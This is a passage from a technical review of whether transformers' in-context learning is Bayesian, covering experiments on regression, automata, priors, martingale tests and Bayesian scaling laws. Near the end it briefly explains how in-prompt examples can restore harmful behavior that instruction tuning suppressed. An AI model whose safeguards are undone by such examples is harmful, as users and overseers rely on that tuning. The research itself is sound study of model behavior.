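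That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the threshold in regression. There, $2^{15}$ vectors of eight numbers make 262,144 quantities to estimate, and 128 million prompts of 16 examples supply almost 8,000 examples for each. By the standard of the topic model, the network had far more data than it needed to memorize the vectors, but further data moved it toward ridge regression, so something must have kept it from memorizing them. Cagnetta and Christensen allow for such an obstacle, but wider embeddings made no difference, which suggests that it was not simply a lack of memory. It is unclear whether the threshold is permanent or would rise with much longer training.

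### New languages from random automata

Regression prompts have little of the structure of text. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used strings from finite automata. A finite automaton consists of states connected by labeled arrows, and the labels along a path form a string. Each random automaton had 4 to 12 states, an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols and one to four arrows leaving each state, with every arrow from a given state equally probable. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the network had to predict each next symbol. None of the test automata had appeared in training, although the same random procedure generated both sets.

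Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures and found that transformers were clearly the most accurate. Most of the others did worse than simple counting methods unless they had a lot of training data. With a single layer, no architecture achieved more than trivial accuracy.

There is no known efficient way to calculate the exact Bayesian prediction for these prompts, because it requires a sum over all possible automata. Akyürek and colleagues instead compared a 12-layer transformer with several simpler predictors, such as a 3-gram model, which looks up what followed the last two symbols earlier in the prompt. They measured the total variation distance between predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

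| Predictor | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| Small network that reweights frequencies of one to three symbols | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Automaton fitted to the prompt | 0.31 |
| True automaton | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were more like those from counting than those from identifying an automaton. In an 8-layer transformer, one attention head gave most weight to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. This is a two-symbol version of an induction head, which matches only the current token.

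However, the distance of 0.36 from the true automaton is not evidence against Bayesian inference. The comparison covered only the first 100 symbols of each prompt, and after so few symbols a Bayesian predictor would also be unsure which automaton had produced them. That uncertainty might even make its predictions look like smoothed counts. The experiment shows that a transformer can handle languages missing from its training, but not whether it does so by weighing possible automata.

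### New regions of a family

In the regression and automaton experiments, the same random procedure generated the training and test tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead excluded part of the task space from training. Their training vectors all had length 1 and lay within a certain angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, so they formed a cap on a sphere. The test vectors covered every angle from that direction, up to nearly opposite the center of the cap.

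With ten-dimensional tasks and no noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it, while those trained on wider caps did well everywhere. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135°. A 120° cap contains about 94 percent of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions and 75 percent in three, yet Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle in both. The share of the surface that training covers therefore can't determine the angle at which the change occurs. Networks with two, three and ten layers also changed at about the same angle.

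A Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap could not generalize to vectors outside it. When the true vector lies outside the cap, more examples move the estimate toward the cap's edge. For a 120° cap and a test vector at 175°, the edge is 55° from the truth, which leaves a squared error of about 0.85 out of a possible 4. Networks that generalized had errors below 0.04. Even networks trained on 45° caps did somewhat better on the far side than a Bayesian limited to the same cap would, though they were still far from doing well there.

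With few examples, the narrow prior helped networks trained on narrow caps predict tasks inside the cap better than ordinary least squares, which makes no assumptions about where the vector lies. Like the memorizing networks, they became more accurate on familiar tasks at the expense of accuracy on others.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training vectors from 4 to 2,048 along with the width of the cap. Some networks handled only the vectors they had trained on, some handled new vectors inside the cap, and some handled the whole sphere. Networks needed both a wide enough cap and enough training vectors to handle the whole sphere. A similar change occurred in a classification task and in regression on small nonlinear networks, where it came at about 60° or 135° depending on how the researchers drew the parameters.

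In another experiment by Panwar and colleagues, the training tasks came from many classes of function. Ten input numbers can form 55 products of two, counting squares. Each class used ten of these products, and each task in a class gave them random weights. The networks trained on between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible classes. With few training classes, they did badly on classes missing from their training. With more, they approached least squares on all 55 products and eventually Lasso, a regression method that favors solutions with few nonzero weights, but they again lost some accuracy on the training classes.

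Panwar and colleagues describe the test classes as new, but every one of them recombines the same 55 products. They are new regions of one larger family, and that may be why the networks could handle them. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a result of this kind for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer layer. Its prediction for a new input $x$ has the form

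$$\hat y=x^\top A\,c,\qquad c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

where $A$ is a matrix that training determines. Because the inputs are random and uncorrelated, $c$ is a rough estimate of the task vector. Training makes $A$ preserve the directions in which the training vectors varied and suppress the rest.

Suppose half the training vectors lie in the plane of the first and second coordinates and half in the plane of the first and third. A vector whose only nonzero coordinates are the second and third lies in neither plane, so it had zero probability in training. The layer can still handle it, because $A$ preserves both of those coordinates. The layer can't handle a vector that points along a fourth coordinate. In general, the layer generalizes to exactly the span of the training vectors, meaning every vector one can build by adding and scaling them.

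The layer generalizes because it cannot represent the narrower prior, the one confined to two planes. Its average squared error depends on the training vectors only through the variances and correlations of their coordinates, so the error is the same whether the vectors lie on two planes or spread smoothly over all three coordinates with the same variances and correlations.

Kwon and colleagues report that their results extend to ordinary transformers, but these models must need more than training tasks that span the test tasks. A narrow cap on a sphere contains vectors that span the entire space, yet networks trained on narrow caps failed outside them. Likewise, ten random classes include about 48 of Panwar and colleagues' 55 products on average, but ten classes were too few. An ordinary transformer is flexible enough to learn the narrower prior, and it seems to need more varied training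 before it generalizes beyond that prior.

The span of the training vectors helps explain why transformers failed to generalize in a test by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), whose result Goddard and colleagues discuss. The test used task vectors at right angles to all the training vectors. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that regression-trained transformers fail when the distribution of prompts shifts, and treats this as evidence that they memorize instead of carrying out least squares. That conclusion seems too strong in general, because a network could perform real regression within the directions it trained on and still fail outside them.

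### New families

Transformers choose well among several families of functions when all of them occur in training. Panwar and colleagues trained one on regression problems whose weight vectors came from two groups. The first coordinate was always 3 in one group and always −3 in the other, and the remaining coordinates were random. At every prompt length, the transformer's errors and the weight vectors implied by its predictions were almost identical to those of the exact Bayesian predictor, which averages over both groups. Panwar and colleagues point out that a network that averages in this way does not need to recognize the group before it starts solving the problem.

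Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found much the same with linear functions of 20 variables, some with 20 nonzero coefficients and some with 2. A network trained on both kinds was about as accurate on each as a network trained on that kind alone. On functions with about four nonzero coefficients, the predictions of the network trained on both kinds fell between those of the two specialized networks. This can't be exact Bayesian averaging, which would have given the two-coefficient family no weight, because a function with two nonzero coefficients can't fit 16 noiseless examples from a function with four.

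The same researchers then trained a network on straight lines and sine waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. It predicted well when one part dominated, because the sum was then close to a function it had been trained on. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and bore little relation to the examples. By contrast, a network trained only on lines roughly predicted the line of best fit. A Bayesian whose prior contained only lines and allowed for some noise would do the same, much like the agent who settles on the 0.7 coin when the real coin has two heads. Without that allowance for noise, no line or sine wave fits a weighted sum of the two, so Bayes' rule gives no prediction to compare with the erratic ones.

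The network's predictions worsened more gradually on rare members of a family it had trained on. The training sine waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The network still predicted well at somewhat unusual frequencies but failed at the extreme ones.

Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning depends more on what the training data cover than on a general ability to extrapolate. This is a fair conclusion for their networks, but they trained each one on only one or two families. Raventós and colleagues' networks also failed on new vectors after training on only a few, and Panwar and colleagues' networks failed on new classes until they had trained on many. The failure on sums of lines and waves could therefore reflect a lack of variety in training rather than a fixed limit of transformers.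 Training on hundreds of different families, including some that are sums of others, would help decide between these explanations. Either way, the results with numbers may not carry over to text. When Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their one-dimensional experiments with tokens instead of numbers, they could not get the training loss to fall significantly.

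## Finding out which prior a trained model has acquired

Raventós and colleagues called their networks non-Bayesian, but the networks came to match ridge regression, which is Bayesian under a wider prior than the training task distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that whether the networks are Bayesian depends on which prior one means.

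The reply is correct, but it makes the Bayesian account very easy to defend. Whenever a critic finds predictions that don't fit one prior, a defender can propose another, so it is unclear what could count against the account.

### Why exchangeable predictors always have a prior

A 1937 theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows how serious this problem is. Suppose a predictor gives a probability to every sequence of coin tosses, however long, and the order of the tosses never affects that probability. Then there is a prior over the coin's bias from which Bayes' rule reproduces all the predictor's forecasts. This holds however the predictor works inside, and whether or not anyone designed it to be Bayesian.

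Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, apply this theorem and a later version by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman to transformers. The later version covers sequences whose probability depends only on the first token and on how often each token follows each other token. If every token keeps recurring, a predictor of such sequences forecasts like a Bayesian who is unsure which Markov chain produced them.

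The theorem fails without the words "however long". If someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball, the two possible orders are equally probable, but no prior over coins gives these probabilities, because any coin can land the same way twice. The urn is empty after two draws, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A transformer has a maximum context length, so the theorem applies to it only as an idealization.

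Calling an exchangeable predictor Bayesian therefore adds no information, but exchangeability itself still rules out some behavior. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 at the start and 0.58 after one head. If it is Bayesian, its forecast after two heads must lie between 0.58 and 0.70, whatever its prior. A predictor that forecast 0.75 would not be Bayesian for any prior over coins, even if shuffling the tosses in its prompt never changed its forecasts. Shuffling the examples in a prompt is therefore too weak a test of exchangeability.

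The theorem does not determine which prior a model has acquired. The prior might contain a single coin, two coins or every coin, and the claim that a model works within a closed hypothesis space is interesting only once we know what that space contains. The model's other forecasts can help identify the prior. For the hypothetical network that trained on two coins, a uniform prior explains the forecast of 0.92 after ten heads, but it also implies a forecast of 2/3 after a single head. If the network's forecast after one head is 0.58, its prior is not uniform.

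### How the implicit prior changes during training

The training process also provides evidence if a theory can predict from it which prior a network will acquire. Such a theory has to explain why some networks change their prior during training. With an intermediate number of training tasks, a network first behaves like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one. This pattern is called transient generalization, and Panwar and colleagues described it as forgetting.

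In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked how two-layer transformers changed during training on eight-dimensional regression. The number of training tasks ranged from 1 to $2^{15}$ across networks, and one additional network was trained with a new task in every prompt. All the training sets shared one task, and at many points in training they recorded each network's predictions on the same 512 prompts from that task. Each prompt yielded 16 predictions, so each snapshot of a network was a list of 8,192 numbers.

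They then looked for the directions in which these lists varied most. One of the two main directions tracked the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, although neither predictor was part of the data. In a plot of these two directions, the paths of networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks bent toward ridge regression on their way to the memorizing predictor. The two directions account for only 27.5 percent of the variation, so the plot omits most of it.

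A preference for simple solutions would explain why ridge regression comes first, and the memorizing predictor's lower training loss would explain why it later replaces ridge regression, but neither would explain the whole sequence. Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades simplicity off against accuracy, and that accuracy counts for more as training goes on.

Wurgaft and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. They treat pretraining as if it were itself a Bayesian learner with two hypotheses, the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. The learner's prior favors the simpler predictor. To estimate complexity, they write each predictor as a program with its data and measure how small standard compression software can make it. The memorizing predictor has to store a table of training tasks, so its complexity $K_{\text{mem}}$ grows with the number of tasks $M$, while $K_{\text{gen}}$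 does not. The evidence is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average training loss, $\Delta L$. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

The exponent $1-\alpha$ accounts for networks learning less from each further step, $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ is a scale factor. The network's prediction is an average of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing one.

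Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, the evidence amounts to $0.1\sqrt N$, and the complexity penalty is 10. After 2,500 steps, the log odds of memorizing are −5, which gives it a weight below 1 percent. The two predictors have equal weight at 10,000 steps, and by 22,500 steps memorizing has more than 99 percent. With a penalty of 20, the weights would not be equal until 40,000 steps. Adding training tasks raises the penalty and also makes the two predictors more alike, which shrinks $\Delta L$, so the time until a network memorizes should grow faster than the number of tasks.

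Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, predicting draws from urns with unknown proportions, and labeling an item after seeing labeled examples. For each configuration, they fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ using some of the training times and numbers of tasks, then predicted the results for the rest.

| Task | Fit to the network's predictions | Correlation of the predicted weight with the network's position between the two predictors |
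|---|---|---|
| Regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is the stronger evidence. Almost any weighting would fit the network's outputs where the two predictors nearly agree, but the formula also gets the weighting right, even though the researchers did not fit it to those positions. The time to memorization did grow faster than the number of tasks, though the last two points deviated from the predicted curve.

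The theory also addresses whether the task-diversity threshold is permanent. Raventós and colleagues found that, with enough tasks, more training moved a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues instead saw networks in the urn task drift slowly toward memorizing, even with many tasks. On their account, the threshold is only the number of tasks above which memorizing takes longer than the experiment lasts, although the time needed to memorize can approach infinity as $\Delta L$ approaches zero. They also found that widening a network's feedforward layers made it memorize more, whereas Raventós and colleagues saw no visible difference with wider embeddings. It isn't clear whether these results conflict or the two kinds of width have different effects.

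Wurgaft and colleagues' theory supports only limited conclusions about closed hypothesis spaces, for two reasons. First, they fitted it to sequences from the training tasks, but the two predictors differ most on tasks missing from training. Second, the weight on each predictor depends on the training but not on the prompt, whereas a Bayesian who was unsure which of two priors was right would use the prompt to help decide.

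A fixed average of two Bayesian predictors isn't generally Bayesian. For example, an equal mix of the forecasts of the agent with two coins and those of an agent with a uniform prior gives two heads followed by a tail a probability of 0.0954, but gives a head, a tail and a head a probability of 0.0942. Because the probability depends on the order, de Finetti's theorem implies that no prior over coins produces these forecasts. The discrepancy is small and disappears as the weight approaches 0 or 1. But taken literally, the formula implies that a network in mid-transition isn't Bayesian in context, even though it describes the network's training as Bayesian.

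### Reading the prior off a model's continuations

Predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics, measures the prior directly. Aswadi and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply it to transformers trained on tasks drawn from a prior. For a network trained on coin tosses, it works like this:

1. Start from an empty prompt, or from some observed tosses.
2. Draw the next toss from the network's predicted probabilities, add it to the sequence, and continue for several hundred tosses.
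3. Calculate the share of heads in the whole sequence, including the prompt.
4. Repeat this many times and plot the shares.

The plot shows the implicit prior if the prompt was empty, and the implicit posterior otherwise.

For example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen 5 heads and 27 tails gives the next toss a 6/34, or 0.176, probability of heads. If the simulated toss is a head, the forecast rises to 0.200, and if it is a tail, it falls to 0.171. The early simulated tosses therefore push each continuation toward its own long-run rate of heads. Across continuations, these rates follow the posterior distribution, with a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. Someone certain that the coin's rate was 0.176 would make the same forecast for the next toss but would not update on the simulated tosses, so the long-run rate in every continuation would be near 0.176.

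Aswadi and colleagues tested this case on a small transformer trained on coins of every bias. They sampled 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each and measured the share of heads in each one. With an empty prompt, the shares closely followed the uniform prior. With a prompt of 5 heads and 27 tails, they followed the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28).

They argue that this reveals more than a comparison of predictions can. In their example, a regression task has two weights, and the only observation is that the input (1, 1) gave the output 1, so the weights add up to about 1. A normal prior leads to a posterior centered on 0.5 for each weight. A spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight a good chance of being exactly zero, leads to a posterior in which one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but either could be the larger one. Both posteriors have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so for the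 input (1, −1) both give a mean prediction of 0, even though under the spike-and-slab posterior the output is probably near 1 or −1.

A single average prediction can thus hide the posterior, but Aswadi and colleagues go too far in suggesting that predictions in general can't reveal it. The continuations consist only of predictions, and they are informative because they also show how each prediction changes with further data.

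### What the method found, and where it fails

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to three families of tasks. In regression, they supplied a random input at each step, let the network generate the output, and fitted a weight vector to the completed sequence by least squares. For draws from an urn with 12 kinds of ball, they counted each kind. For Markov chains with 10 states, they counted how often each state followed each other state. With few training tasks, the recovered prior matched the training tasks in all three families. The recovered posteriors compared with the exact ones as follows:

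| Family | Training tasks | Prompt from a training task | Prompt from a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 8 | memorizing posterior | matches neither reference |
| Urns | 8 | memorizing posterior | memorizing posterior |
| Markov chains | 4 | memorizing posterior, less closely | memorizing posterior, less closely |

In the urn experiment, the network's hypothesis space was clearly closed. Given draws from an unfamiliar urn, the network continued them as if they came from the eight urns in its training. Aswadi and colleagues attribute the looser match for Markov chains partly to the difficulty of tracking each chain's 90 free probabilities with only about 100,000 weights.

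As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one in all three families, including urns, where the network's next-draw predictions on 16-draw prompts did not show the shift. Transient generalization also appeared in every family, with 32 training tasks for regression and urns and 8 for Markov chains.

These results partly answer the objection that the Bayesian account can't be falsified. If a network is Bayesian, updating its recovered prior on a prompt must give its recovered posterior. With few training tasks, the urn and Markov chain networks pass this test. The regression network passes on familiar prompts but fails on new ones, where updating its recovered prior, which contains the eight training tasks, does not give its recovered posterior.

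Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network really departs from both reference posteriors or the method is invalid for this network. The method produces a plot even for a predictor that has no prior over coins. For example, a model that gives each toss a 0.9 probability of repeating the last one will generate long sequences with about half heads. The plot would suggest near certainty that the coin is fair, even though the model predicts another head with probability 0.9 after each head. Similarly, in regression, the least-squares step returns a weight vector even if the generated outputs don't follow a straight line.

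Sampling can show where most of a prior's probability lies, but it can't show that the space of tasks is closed, because a task missing from the samples may still have a small probability. The researchers recovered the regression prior from 3,000 continuations. If the network's prior gave tasks other than the eight training tasks a total probability of one in ten thousand, those continuations would probably include none of them. But a prompt that fits all eight training tasks badly could raise the probability of those other tasks to near certainty, as a long run of heads does for a two-headed coin with a small prior.

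For urns and regression, the method is valid if the model's continuations eventually behave like an exchangeable sequence. Several known conditions guarantee this, but Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of them for their networks. Other researchers tried to check one condition on TabPFN, a transformer of the kind Müller and colleagues introduced, but the check needed so many simulated continuations that the result was inconclusive. A recovered distribution that matches a known answer is good evidence that the method worked, so the method is most trustworthy where researchers could already calculate the answer. It is not known whether the method works on large language models. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, and researchers have not agreed on how to calculate a "task" from a page of it.

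### A prior supplied in the prompt

One can also let the user supply the prior instead of measuring one that training has fixed. The network in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* receives 20 complete datasets of 50 examples each, followed by the dataset it has to make predictions about. The tasks behind all 21 datasets come from the same prior, which differs from one training sequence to the next. In the main regression experiment, each of a task's eight weights is normally distributed around a common mean, which is drawn uniformly between −8 and 8.

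The Bayesian calculation for this setup has two levels. Writing $\lambda$ for the prior's unknown settings, such as the common mean, the earlier datasets imply a prior for the new task's weights $w$:

$$p(w\mid \text{earlier datasets})=\int p(w\mid\lambda)\;p(\lambda\mid\text{earlier datasets})\,d\lambda$$

The network's predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian reference that performs this calculation. A network without the earlier datasets did worse, especially when the new dataset was small and the prior mattered most.

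The match could be misleading if the network treated all the examples as evidence about a single task. To check this, the researchers kept the new dataset fixed, varied the earlier ones, and compared the network with a reference that does pool the examples this way. The network's predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian who knew the true prior than to the reference's. With more earlier datasets, the predictions also depended less on which ones had been drawn from the prior, as expected if the network uses them to estimate the prior. The average divergence between predictions from different draws was 0.0074 in networks trained with 1 earlier dataset and 0.0009 in those trained with 30.

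Being able to change the prior without retraining is useful, but training still fixes a prior one level up, the distribution $p(\lambda)$. If we treat each pair $(\lambda,w)$ as a single hypothesis and the entire context as evidence, the procedure is ordinary conditioning, which can't give probability to a pair that had none before.

Experiments with heavy-tailed priors, under which extreme weights are common, show such a limit. The priors were Student's t distributions, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. A network trained at about 20 degrees of freedom still predicted well at 2.7, but its predictions worsened at 1, where the distribution has no mean. The two-level Bayesian reference showed almost the same pattern, and both did well on very heavy tails when training had included such tails.

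When the common mean lay outside the training range of −8 to 8, however, the network predicted better from few examples than the reference did. The researchers conjecture that the network extrapolates to new priors. This raises the same problem as the match with ridge regression, because the network may have acquired a wider distribution over priors than the one it trained on.

Other departures don't look Bayesian. A network trained with up to 10 earlier datasets had an average divergence from the correct predictions of 0.0014 when it received 10 and 0.031 when it received 20. More data about the prior should have helped, and the Bayesian reference stayed at about 0.002. The researchers suspect the longer input caused the errors. On real temperature records, adding two datasets from the same region lowered the log loss from −2.02 to −2.33 when training covered the whole year. When training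 covered only the first half, adding them raised the log loss on the second half from −0.39 to 7.13.

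## Testing whether a language model's predictions are coherent

Nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian prediction for a large language model, because nobody can list its training tasks, and it isn't known whether sampling can recover its prior. But some properties hold for every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data, so researchers can test for them without knowing the prior. A model that lacks one of these properties isn't applying Bayes' rule to exchangeable examples under any prior.

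### The martingale property

Suppose an agent has seen $n$ tosses of a coin, $x_{1:n}$. She has a prediction for the next toss, and she can also work out what she would predict for the toss after that, for each way the next one might land. If she weights those later predictions by the probability of each outcome, she gets

$$\sum_{x}P(X_{n+1}=x\mid x_{1:n})\,P(X_{n+2}=H\mid x_{1:n},x)=P(X_{n+2}=H\mid x_{1:n})=P(X_{n+1}=H\mid x_{1:n})$$

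where $H$ stands for heads. The first equality is the law of total probability. The second comes from exchangeability. She has seen neither toss and their order doesn't matter, so heads is equally probable on both. Her current prediction is therefore the average of her possible next predictions.

With a uniform prior and 3 heads in 4 tosses, she gives heads a probability of $(3+1)/(4+2)=2/3$. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average is

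$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac{14}{21}=\tfrac23$$

An agent's belief in a fixed hypothesis has this same martingale property when she plans to condition on the data. The property holds there for any kind of data, but for predictions of the next observation it requires exchangeability.

The property fixes the average of the later predictions but not how far apart they are. Predictions of 0.8 after a head and 0.4 after a tail would also average 2/3, and would suit an agent less sure of the coin's rate. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.4 would average 0.73, which no prior over coins allows.

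A language model satisfies the first equality automatically. Its token probabilities multiply to give a probability for every whole sequence, so its prediction for a later token is always the average of the predictions it would make after each possible sequence of tokens in between. Only the second equality can fail, which happens when the model predicts something different for later positions than for the next one. The model's probabilities still don't contradict one another in that case.

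### Tests on GPT-4 and earlier models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug company that knows the results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company asks a language model to generate the other 50 and uses the completed data to decide whether to stop early. A model that predicts tokens can do this because it also defines a distribution over whole examples and datasets, as *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) explains. The generated patients contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the model's predictions. When they do, Falck and colleagues call it an introspective hallucination.

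They ran three experiments on artificial data:

| Experiment | Source of the data | Observed | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 or 100 |
| Numbers | normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Patients, described in words | half have a symptom; the disease has probability 0.7 with it and 0.3 without | 80 | 40 |

These are the main settings, and they also tried others. The models were Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model continued the data many times, and the researchers calculated three statistics from the continuations:

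- $T_1$ compares the average of the first generated value with the averages of later ones. For a Bayesian they are equal. With the normal data, the researchers also compared the averages of the squares.
- $T_2$ compares how closely a generated value is related to the next value and to one several places later. A Bayesian's generated tosses are related only because they share a coin, so the distance between them shouldn't matter.
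- $T_3$ measures uncertainty. The researchers estimated the coin's rate from each continuation and took the range that contained the middle half of the estimates.

Finite samples vary by chance, so Falck and colleagues put an exact Bayesian predictor through the same procedure and checked whether each model's $T_1$ and $T_2$ fell within that predictor's 95 percent interval. With 25 generated tosses, most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for the coins with rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more common with 100 tosses. On the normally distributed data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient data.

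The researchers measured uncertainty on the fair coin, where all the models had roughly passed with short continuations. A Bayesian's spread halves when the data quadruples. The spread for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than that, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That seems right for exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data by these models. Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than failures on short ones because, as the researchers note, a model with a 1 percent chance of going astray at each step will do so in 22 percent of 25-step continuations and 63 percent of 100-step continuations. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers. The results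 also come from models that newer ones have long since replaced.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five the model had given independently removed much of the drift, and fine-tuning the model to be consistent also reduced it.

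Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A model that repeats its last toss with probability 0.9 has stable averages, yet after a head it gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next toss and 0.82 on the one after, so it violates the property.

### Coin flips and discounted evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favourable conclusion from open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 and Mistral. They asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. When told how biased the coin was, models without instruction tuning changed their predictions little and still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent. Showing them actual flips worked much better. Three flips helped considerably, though even 100 didn't bring the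 predictions fully into line with the coin's bias.

To follow the updates step by step, they used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating keeps a count of heads and a count of tails. Gupta and colleagues instead multiplied both counts by a discount factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad P(\text{heads next})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

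With $\gamma=1$, this is Bayes' rule for a coin that never changes. With a smaller $\gamma$, old flips gradually lose their weight, and the total weight of all past flips levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$. The best-fitting values for three models, with that total in brackets, were:

| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
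| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

The paper understates the problem with updating when it calls the discount on old flips slight and attributes most errors to poor priors. A predictor that never has more than two flips' worth of evidence can't learn a coin's rate, however good its prior. But the coin's rate did change during the sequence, and a Bayesian who thought it might change would also discount old flips.

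The discounted rule also shows that the martingale test can miss order effects. Start with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail and set $\gamma=0.5$. After a head, the prediction is 0.75. A second head would raise it to 0.875 and a tail would lower it to 0.375. The average of these, weighted by their predicted probabilities, is 0.75, as the martingale property requires. The same holds for any $\gamma$. But the prediction is 0.375 after a head then a tail, and 0.625 after a tail then a head. A model could therefore pass $T_1$ even though its predictions depend on order. Discounting might also explain the slow fall in uncertainty that Falck and colleagues found, since a predictor that discounts old tosses gains little certainty from additional ones.

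Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 coin flips one at a time and compared their predictions with those that follow from a uniform prior. Small models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions often moved too far toward 0 or 1. Small models also gave visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived in a single prompt instead of over many turns of conversation.

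The larger models may overshoot partly because they are asked to predict the next flip. If heads has come up 75 times in 100, the best single answer is "heads", so a model tuned to give good answers might put nearly all its probability on heads. That probability would then reflect the model's choice of answer more than its estimate of the coin's bias.

### Fitting a Bayesian learning curve

Another approach is to ask whether a model improves with more examples at the rate that Bayes' rule predicts. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for this rate. Suppose every example has probability $P_m$ under task $m$, which has prior $\rho_m$. After $n$ examples, the probability of the next one is

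$$\frac{\sum_m P_m^{\,n+1}\rho_m}{\sum_m P_m^{\,n}\rho_m}$$

In the example of the two coins with rates 0.7 and 0.3, if every toss lands heads, the formula gives the same predictions as applying Bayes' rule toss by toss. In practice, Arora and colleagues multiply $n$ by an adjustable efficiency $K$, because examples differ in length and in how informative they are.

They trained small transformers on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues, and fitted the Bayesian formula and three other curves to the results. All four fitted the complete data about equally well, with errors of 0.027 to 0.028 relative to the average probability. When they fitted the curves to only the first 5 percent of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for the others. The fitted priors were roughly uniform over the five concepts, as in the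 training data, and efficiency rose with the length of the examples.

Recovering a known prior is good evidence that the formula's parameters are meaningful on GINC. It is weaker evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule exactly, because any $K$ other than 1 gives the examples more or less weight than the rule would. The formula also treats all examples of a task as identical, so it can't capture any effect of their order.

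Arora and colleagues also applied it to models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, they found that the tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but not how readily examples in the prompt could bring that behavior back. The Bayesian account explains this. If training cuts a behavior's odds to one in a million and each example is ten times as probable under that behavior as under the alternatives, six examples restore even odds.

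### How much the order of examples costs

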